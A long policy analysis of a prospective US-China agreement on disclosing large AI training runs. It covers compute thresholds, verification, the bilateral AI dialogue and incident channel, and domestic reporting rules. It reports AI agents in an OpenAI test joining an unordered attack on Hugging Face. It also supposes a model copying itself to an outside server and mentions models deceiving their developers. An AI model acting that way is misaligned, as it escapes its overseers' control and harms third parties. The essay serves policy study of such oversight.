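# A US-China agreement on AI training transparency: prospects, obstacles and lessons from arms control

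## What would an agreement on AI training transparency require?

An agreement on AI training transparency would commit the United States and China, alone or with other states, to tell each other about the largest computations they use to build AI models. It might also let each side check what the other says. By late 2026 the two governments had agreed on a line for warning of serious AI incidents, but on nothing that covers training. (US officials have said "super intelligence" since September 2026 for what researchers call AI.)

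### Training runs and why they are visible

The AI models at issue are very large files of numbers called weights. To set the weights, a developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next word, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this for weeks or months. This whole process is called a training run. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. Running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks is called inference.

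Training a large AI model requires thousands of AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic involved. The chips must constantly exchange data, so developers house them together in data centres with their own large supplies of power and cooling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical account of its Llama 3 models, describes a cluster of 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one building. Meta used up to 16,000 of them to train a model with 405 billion weights. The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Meta's run took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOPs.

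Most proposals for international oversight of AI start from the fact that chips are easier to trace and harder to copy than code and data. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, points out that large clusters are hard to hide, that outsiders can count and measure computing power, and that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief also estimates that training computation has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. If that growth continues, the largest training runs will remain affordable to only a few organisations.

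### How big is a run of 10^26 FLOP?

A rule about large training runs needs a compute threshold above which it applies. A 2023 US reporting order, since revoked, used 10^26 FLOP, which is a useful example for estimating the hardware a large run needs.

NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. No run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips. Meta got between 38% and 43% of it. At about 40%, one chip does 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, and the rest is division:

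- 4 x 10^14 operations x 86,400 seconds = about 3.5 x 10^19 FLOP per chip per day
- 10^26 / (3.5 x 10^19) = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days / 100 days = about 29,000 chips

At 700 watts each, those chips alone draw some 20 megawatts, before cooling and networking.

This calculation assumes H100-class chips, 16-bit arithmetic, steady 40% utilisation and no stoppages, and it counts only the final run, not the experiments before it. Some of these assumptions understate the chips or time a developer would need. By the same arithmetic, Meta's run should have taken 16,384 chips about 67 days, but Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) put it at "several months" in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*. Meta added chips in stages and recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors alone. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic can instead overstate the number of chips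 needed, because the H100's peak speed doubles in an 8-bit format. At the same utilisation, 14,500 chips would then be enough. A government that truthfully declared "29,000 chips for 100 days" could therefore be describing 10^26 FLOP or twice that, so a useful declaration would also have to state the chip type and number format.

### What the two sides could tell each other

Incident reporting requires the least disclosure. One government tells the other, for example, that a model has escaped its developer's control or that an ongoing attack is not deliberate. This reveals a failure but very little about what either country is building.

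Advance notice of a large training run reveals the pace of AI development. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sketches a scheme in which a developer notifies its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the computing provider confirms the notice before granting access to the chips. At a minimum, a notice between governments would contain a date and a statement that the run will exceed the threshold.

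Adding the training run's planned FLOP, chips and address lets the other side compare those details with satellite images. But it also identifies a potential military target, and the Board warns that even basic facts about location or capacity can expose other strategic secrets.

Safety test results reveal more about the model itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, gives the example of tests that measure how far a model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. Such results are useful only if the recipient believes that the tested model is the one in use, which has to be shown separately and is harder to show.

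Inspecting data centres is the most intrusive step. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors who visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. They write that such visits could begin at once, because inspections depend more on access than on new technology. Many of the less intrusive alternatives still need years of development, so a government that wants checks soon would have to give foreign inspectors more access to its data centres.

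The order is rough, because a state that fears sabotage might disclose a test score more readily than a facility's address, while a company whose advantage lies in its methods might rather disclose the address.

### Telling, checking and limiting

Public debate often conflates three commitments: disclosure, verification and limits. Disclosure means that a state declares, for example, that a training run above 10^26 FLOP began on a given date at a given site. Verification means that the other state can find out whether the declaration is true and complete. A limit prohibits a training run or allows it only under certain conditions. An agreement could contain disclosure alone, disclosure with verification, or all three.

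The main argument for requiring only disclosure is that a state loses much less if the other side cheats than it would under an agreement to restrain development. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. A state that discloses honestly to a dishonest partner gives up some secrecy, but it keeps its model and can start the next one. It also keeps whatever it learned from the declarations that were true, and officials on both sides get practice at exchanging declarations.

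Disclosure could calm the rivalry or intensify it, depending on what each side already believes about the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists a lower risk of an "AI arms race" among the possible benefits of transparency, which is plausible if each side has been overestimating the other. But if a government has been underestimating its rival, an accurate disclosure that the rival's training run is three times larger than its own could make it speed up.

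Requiring states to report large training runs instead of limiting them does not make verification much easier, either. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of computing power are what the state says they are, and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. The central violation of both a duty to report runs above 10^26 FLOP and a ban on them would be an undeclared run of that size, and an inspector would look for it in much the same way under both rules. But a state that may do the run openly has less reason to hide it, so the parties to a reporting agreement could probably accept weaker checks.

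### The legal form

The choice of legal form matters because it determines who must consent at home. A treaty binds the parties under international law, and an American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify one. An executive agreement can also bind the United States internationally, but the president concludes it without that vote, under a statute or the president's own constitutional powers. An executive agreement is therefore quicker to conclude and usually easier for a later president to leave. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and important agreements.

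A political commitment, such as a joint statement by two leaders, creates no legal duty. Each side complies because it expects to gain from the other's compliance, or because breaking its promise would embarrass it. This may be enough for incident warnings and simple notices, but it would be a poor basis for inspection. Foreign inspectors need permission under domestic law to enter a private company's data centre, and a joint statement does not provide it.

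### Why FLOP is a poor measure of danger

A threshold in FLOP is convenient because the developer knows roughly how many FLOP a training run will use before it begins, and an outsider can relate that number to chips and electricity, as in the calculation above. But the number is only a proxy for risk, and events since 2024 have made it a worse one.

Better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on computing power. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it.

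Training after the main run creates a newer difficulty. Developers now take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the process rewards successful attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had until recently used about 100 times as much computation in the main run as in everything after it. The research group estimates that the new techniques let developers cut the main run roughly tenfold for the same performance. It concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still beat it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. These are outside estimates, since OpenAI does not publish the figures, but if they are right, ranking models by FLOP would place GPT-5 below a model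 it outperforms on those tasks. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also casts doubt on such rankings. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's main run used more data than any other model's to that date, but that assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because developers would soon exhaust the easy gains and return to larger totals. In OpenAI's benchmark data, a gain that takes 100 times more inference typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, therefore expects most further progress of this kind to come from inference.

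If he is right, this is a bigger problem for thresholds, because inference happens after the training run is over. A model can work longer on a problem, or try it many times and keep the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in the main training run. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference (four tenfold steps, worth 2.8) would then perform about as well as one trained with 10^27, though its training run would be far below a threshold of 10^26. Ord cautions that many techniques stop helping beyond some point, that the gains are largest for tasks such as mathematics and programming where a machine can check the answer, and that the user pays the extra cost every time. But a state that wanted very high performance on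 a few important tasks could afford it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the threshold rules of the European Union, the United States and Britain and finds nothing on inference in any of them.

Distillation is an especially awkward case for Washington and Beijing. A developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability. The weaker model's FLOP total does not include the compute used to train the stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Three US security agencies made a broader accusation in a September 2026 advisory, claiming that distillation gives Chinese firms "significantly shorter AI development timelines" (reported in ITPro's *What is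 AI distillation?*). China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's report for the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

Both governments have an interest in their version of events. Better evidence on how common distillation is comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which appeared in The Straits Times in November 2026. It found that distillation from US models had moved from university experiments to mainstream industrial use, but that it cannot copy a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Distillation therefore weakens a compute threshold without making it meaningless,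 because the strongest models still come from large training runs.

Ansari's conclusion that thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient alone seems right, though this is a smaller problem for a transparency agreement than for a ban. If crossing the threshold only requires a developer to file a notice, a false alarm leads to some paperwork and some loss of secrecy. Missing a dangerous model that stays below the threshold is the more serious error, and the obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Ord considers adding a second threshold, at perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training equips them to benefit from heavy inference. By the arithmetic used earlier, such a run needs about 290 H100s for 100 days, a modest purchase for a company or a university. That is far fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues take as the scale their methods can oversee,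 and a room holding 290 chips would not stand out in a satellite picture.

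## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI so far?

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their officials would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI systems. The agreement did not require either government to report anything about its own systems.

### One round of talks and one sentence on nuclear weapons

The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, no common project and no rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter post that compares the two governments' accounts. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese described it in nearly the same words. But the Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about US restrictions on China's AI industry.

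The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with the technology agencies in support. Geopolitechs takes this as a sign that Beijing mainly wanted the talks to steady the wider relationship. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and brought officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies, which suggests that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in making any rules, but the United States did not endorse that.

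Both sides said they were interested in continuing the talks, but no second round followed. No single event explains this. China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024, and after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in AI safety talks with Beijing. Most of what the two governments said to each other about AI concerned chip exports.

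At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi also affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a post in the AI Safety in China newsletter, credits the Geneva talks with this agreement. That is plausible, since officials may have prepared it in May for their leaders to adopt in November, but the public accounts of the talks do not show that they did.

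The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the human who makes it may depend heavily on machines. If software detects the incoming missiles, estimates their targets and recommends a response, an officer with a few minutes to decide has only formal control. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, Tsinghua University researcher Sun Chenghao considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on red lines and more detailed controls. So far they have not published any such red lines or controls, and neither has offered to show the other how its command system works.

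### The restart in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then.

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that Washington emphasized deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Even members of the American delegation differed on AI. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but also that guardrails are hard to propose to a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, counting the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements and saying their purpose was to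 keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups. The Chinese announcement gave no details about the scope of the talks.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they did not start for four months. By then he had a second danger to discuss.

### AI agents and the fear of a mistaken attack

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents when some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had ordered the attack, which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, described in an independent investigation published that August.

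Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In May he had mentioned only non-state actors. The addition of uncontrolled agents fits the events of July, although his reported remarks do not mention Hugging Face. In May, before the attack, another Tsinghua researcher, Xiao Qian, had already recommended that the two governments set up a way to communicate about incidents, warning that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

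The July attack illustrates her concern. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, investigators in Beijing would have traced the intrusion to computers rented by an American company, and officials would have had to judge whether the US government was behind it. A prompt call from Washington could have helped. But the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. Until then, Washington would have had nothing to pass on. An incident channel between governments can therefore work only as fast as companies report to their own government.

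### Two texts from one summit

Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. The subject had passed from the diplomats who led in Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A Chinese state radio report by 杨 (2026), *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心*, calls the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, which explains why both governments then wrote of a "next" one.

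Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two sides issued no joint statement, according to *中美成果清單比較*, a comparison of the results by the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Each published its own list. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the AI passages of the White House fact sheet. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) carries the Chinese list of eight outcomes, in which AI is seventh.

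| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |
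| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no agreement on a new term |
| Related military items | Trump promoted arms control talks with China and Russia | The two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon |

The AI commitments in the two governments' texts are almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the sentences together and each government then substituted its own term. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because, he says, "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to stay silent about an incident could in theory argue that the American text doesn't cover ordinary models. Nothing so far indicates that either government reads it that way.

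The military memorandum deserves more attention than the vocabulary. Armed forces that can reach each other quickly are less likely to treat a runaway program as the start of a war, so a working military line would address some of the same danger as the AI channel. As of 25 September, the two militaries had agreed to sign the memorandum but had not yet done so.

### An incident channel without rules

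Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to Arab48, the White House document also does not specify which agencies would run the channel or how.

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. About the channel, he said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,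 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, so on the public record it was still only a plan.

Without an agreed definition, the two governments could disagree about which incidents to report. If a model under test copied itself to an outside server and its developer shut it down within an hour, Washington might regard this as a company's internal problem, while Beijing might regard it as exactly the kind of event it wanted to hear about. If Beijing later learned of it from a newspaper, it could complain, but it could not say that Washington had broken a promise. A government could also send a false warning. After ordering a cyberattack, it could use the channel to blame a rogue agent, and the recipient would have only its own evidence from the attack to judge the claim by.

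Leaving these points open probably made agreement easier. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". A president with that view can accept a telephone line more easily than a list of reporting duties.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Several claims about an AI agreement emerged from the meeting, but they are not equally well established.

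In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi calls on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump speaks of more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (the report uses this term for Trump's remarks and "AI" for Xi's). The only joint agreement in the report is an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the general formula for the two countries' relationship. The report contains nothing on military AI, guardrails or the incident channel. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's report on the summit, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

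Bessent described a much firmer result. On 20 November he told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also quotes him making the narrower claim that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that selects and attacks a vehicle without human approval would violate the first version but comply with the second, provided that a human had launched the operation as a whole. Either version would go well beyond the Lima statement, which concerns only nuclear weapons. But without a Chinese text that confirms it, Bessent's account is evidence only of what the US side believes was agreed.

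Reports of "minimum guardrails" have a weaker basis. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents them as an agreement, but the phrase probably comes from an interview Trump gave NBC on the day of the meeting. He said that both leaders thought some limits on super intelligence were a good thing, at least at a minimum. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that when the interviewer asked what the minimum was, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions.

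Trump then went further, telling Fox News that he and Xi would work together on reasonable rules for AI, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. At a White House press conference on 20 November, he said that they had agreed to draw up AI safety rules jointly, as Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) reports. This may reflect a real intention, and it is a notable change from his doubts in May. But a shared wish to write rules is far short of actual rules, and Xi's published words call only for more communication and coordination.

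### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. The Korea Times took the September promise of a "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue. If that reading is right, the two governments can claim to have kept their timetable. If they meant a separate session of officials, there is no sign of one in the Chinese account of Shenzhen or in Bessent's reported remarks afterwards. Exchanging testing practices would require such a session, because people who test models would have to take part.

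As of early December 2026, the two leaders are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known agenda is mostly trade. They have to settle a set of tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce that expires in January.

### Nothing on training runs, and nothing to verify

None of the agreements published so far requires either government to disclose a training run. The September lists and the Chinese account of Shenzhen include no compute threshold, declaration requirement, advance notice of training or right to visit a data centre. The exchange of testing practices would come closest, but Bessent said only that he expected it. It would also reveal less than an exchange of results, because a government can explain how it tests whether models help with biological weapons without disclosing how any model scored or how many chips trained it.

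The incident channel could indirectly reveal a training run. If a model escaped its developer's control during training, the other side would learn from an honest warning that the run existed. The sender would still decide whether to give a warning and how much to disclose.

The texts also do not provide for verification. The pledge on nuclear weapons, and the wider military one that Bessent described, would be especially hard to check, because the difference between a system that waits for a human and one that does not can be a change in software. An inspector who watched an officer approve every step would not know whether the system still needed that approval the next day. Large training runs are harder to hide than software changes, so a promise to report them would be easier to check than the promises the two governments have already made. Either side could propose such a promise within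 the dialogue, whose stated subject is the risks and benefits of AI.

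## What do the two governments know about training runs at home?

A government that promised to report large training runs would first have to learn of them from its own companies. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has a published rule that requires developers to tell the national government when they plan or start such a run.

Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, raise the same problem for the incident channel. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the Spanish version of their October 2026 essay for Project Syndicate, they argue that a government might be willing to use the channel but have nothing to send, because companies in both countries do not currently supply the information it would need.

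### The American reporting rule of 2023

For a little over a year, the US government had a reporting rule for AI training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers and owners of very large computing clusters. Developers had to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP, planned or under way, along with their safety test results and the measures they took to protect the model weights. Cluster owners had to report the location and computing power of their clusters.

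The cluster threshold was a peak of 10^20 operations a second. An H100 peaks at just under 10^15 in 16-bit arithmetic, so only a site with about 100,000 of them would have reached the threshold. Yet 29,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The government would have heard about such a run from its developer, but would have had no separate report on the site to compare with the developer's account.

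The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover runs planned for the following six months. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the proposal, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct. A president could try again under the same statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. That is probably the quickest way to create a federal reporting duty, since it needs no new law.

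### What the states collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later reinforcement learning. But a developer that crosses the threshold does not have to announce the run. Its main disclosure comes at release, when it must publish a report on the model's capabilities and the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains.

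One duty in California's SB 53 applies even to unreleased models. The bill's text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. These summaries are due every three months or on another written schedule, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. A summary could reveal that an unreleased model exists, but by then most of the training would be over.

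Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California may share the reports with the federal government and can keep them out of public records, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). So California could legally pass a company's warning to Washington, which could then legally pass it to Beijing.

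This route is slow, and few events would qualify. The statute counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California about it, although it is the kind of event the incident channel is meant for.

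Lawmakers have taken up the same subject in New York, with the RAISE Act, and in Illinois, with SB 315. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like California's law, it mainly covers safety plans and incidents, and it would not give anyone advance notice of a training run.

### Voluntary access in Washington

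US federal agencies see what companies agree to show them. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The agencies also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A developer may give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly creates no licence or permit requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

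A threshold based on test scores avoids the main weakness of a FLOP threshold, which is that FLOP is a poor proxy for danger. But officials can apply it only once there is a model to test, which is too late for notice of training. The US threshold is also secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing the framework that came out of the order. Washington could hardly ask Beijing to report every model above a score that Washington will not disclose.

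Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) sets out the terms of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. An internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and both report to a committee of the company's board. Nobody has to report to the government. The Accord also names no official auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

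The Accord is voluntary, though lawyers at Arnold & Porter think a company that publicly breaks its commitments could still face action for deceiving consumers or investors. That might make the signatories more careful, but officials would still not learn what the companies are training.

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Under its reported charter, the group will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to report, so an answer is due in early 2027. It has no published role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Even if the group recommends the requirement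 and Congress agrees, a requirement to report those incidents would not cover training runs.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

A small Commerce Department office, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), holds most of the US government's technical knowledge of advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards. American officials therefore already have information about unreleased models that Beijing would like. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear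 risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

Washington has no rule requiring a company to report that it is training a model, but it can stop the company from offering one. The Commerce Department did this when it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models this year. CAISSI's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision. The centre cannot demand a model or stop a release, and no company or agency is legally required to follow its advice, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains.

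The centre is short of money and leadership. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, and Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million. Britain's equivalent has almost six times as much by Lee and Hedlin's figures and about eight times by the Associated Press's. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers one, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Lee and Hedlin cite. The Associated Press also found in November that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting to the White House might help a future agreement if it brings the testers closer to the people who negotiate with China, but it would also give Beijing more reason to doubt the centre's test results, because the president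 would have direct influence over it.

### China: registration, ministries and visits to laboratories

China regulates its AI companies more heavily, but its best-known rules also apply only from release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures exempt research and development that the public cannot use, and set no compute threshold. A developer may therefore have to register even a modest chatbot, but can carry out a very large training run without registering until it wants to offer the result to the public.

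More recent rules regulate model behaviour more closely. Lee and Hedlin write that the CAC now requires security tests, traceability of models, controls on their behaviour, and safeguards against technical vulnerabilities and loss of control. Lee and Hedlin mention no duty to report the training itself.

The CAC shares oversight with the industry ministry, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, according to Lee and Hedlin. The commerce ministry handles technology exports, and the Asia Society analysis adds the security services and the army to the list. In both countries, according to that analysis, authority rests with officials who don't know how to test advanced models rather than with the people who do. Lee and Hedlin write that many of China's best technical people work in private research institutes, which cannot demand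 access to a company's strongest models or inspect its records.

The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test models at home. It is therefore unclear which Chinese organization the American institute could compare test results with.

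Beijing can also get information by asking laboratories directly, without a published rule. Lee and Hedlin report that officials from the CAC and the NDRC have gone into Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. A July Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), describes similar talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, but says the commerce ministry led them and the NDRC attended. These may be separate meetings or two accounts of one effort. Both accounts describe talks about who should get finished models. Officials who can summon Alibaba to discuss that could presumably also ask what it plans to train next, but there is no public evidence that they do so regularly.

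### What a notification duty looks like

The European Union already requires the kind of reporting the two governments would need. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will.

The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example, which need 100 days for 10^26 FLOP, do about 10^24 a day and would cross the European threshold on day 10. Even a developer that had not foreseen this would have to notify the European Commission by day 24, with three quarters of the run left. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, so they can notify it earlier. The Commission can fine developers that do not comply.

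The duty has a large gap for this purpose because it covers only models meant for the European market. A company that keeps a model for its own use can stay outside it, and the Act exempts military systems altogether. But the duty does apply to foreign developers, so an American or Chinese company that wants to sell a large model in Europe must give Brussels information that its own government has no published rule for collecting.

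The European example suggests that the missing information is not technically hard to get. Developers already have the number, and filing it costs little. Washington and Beijing lack it because they have not required developers to report it.

### How far Lee and Hedlin are right

No US federal statute specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and two bills that would help, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Companies have still shared some information, but they chose what to disclose and when. CAISI has tested unreleased models, OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic later reported similar incidents of its own, as the think tank IFP notes.

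Their claim that China's government faces no political obstacles is less convincing. They themselves describe overlapping ministries, and agencies that promote investment may want different things from a reporting rule than agencies that police content. They also leave out China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which since November 2025 have given network operators at most four hours to report a serious incident. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, the bank would have to tell the authorities. It is much less clear that a Chinese laboratory would have to report that its own agent had broken into a company abroad, which is the case the US government would most want to know about.

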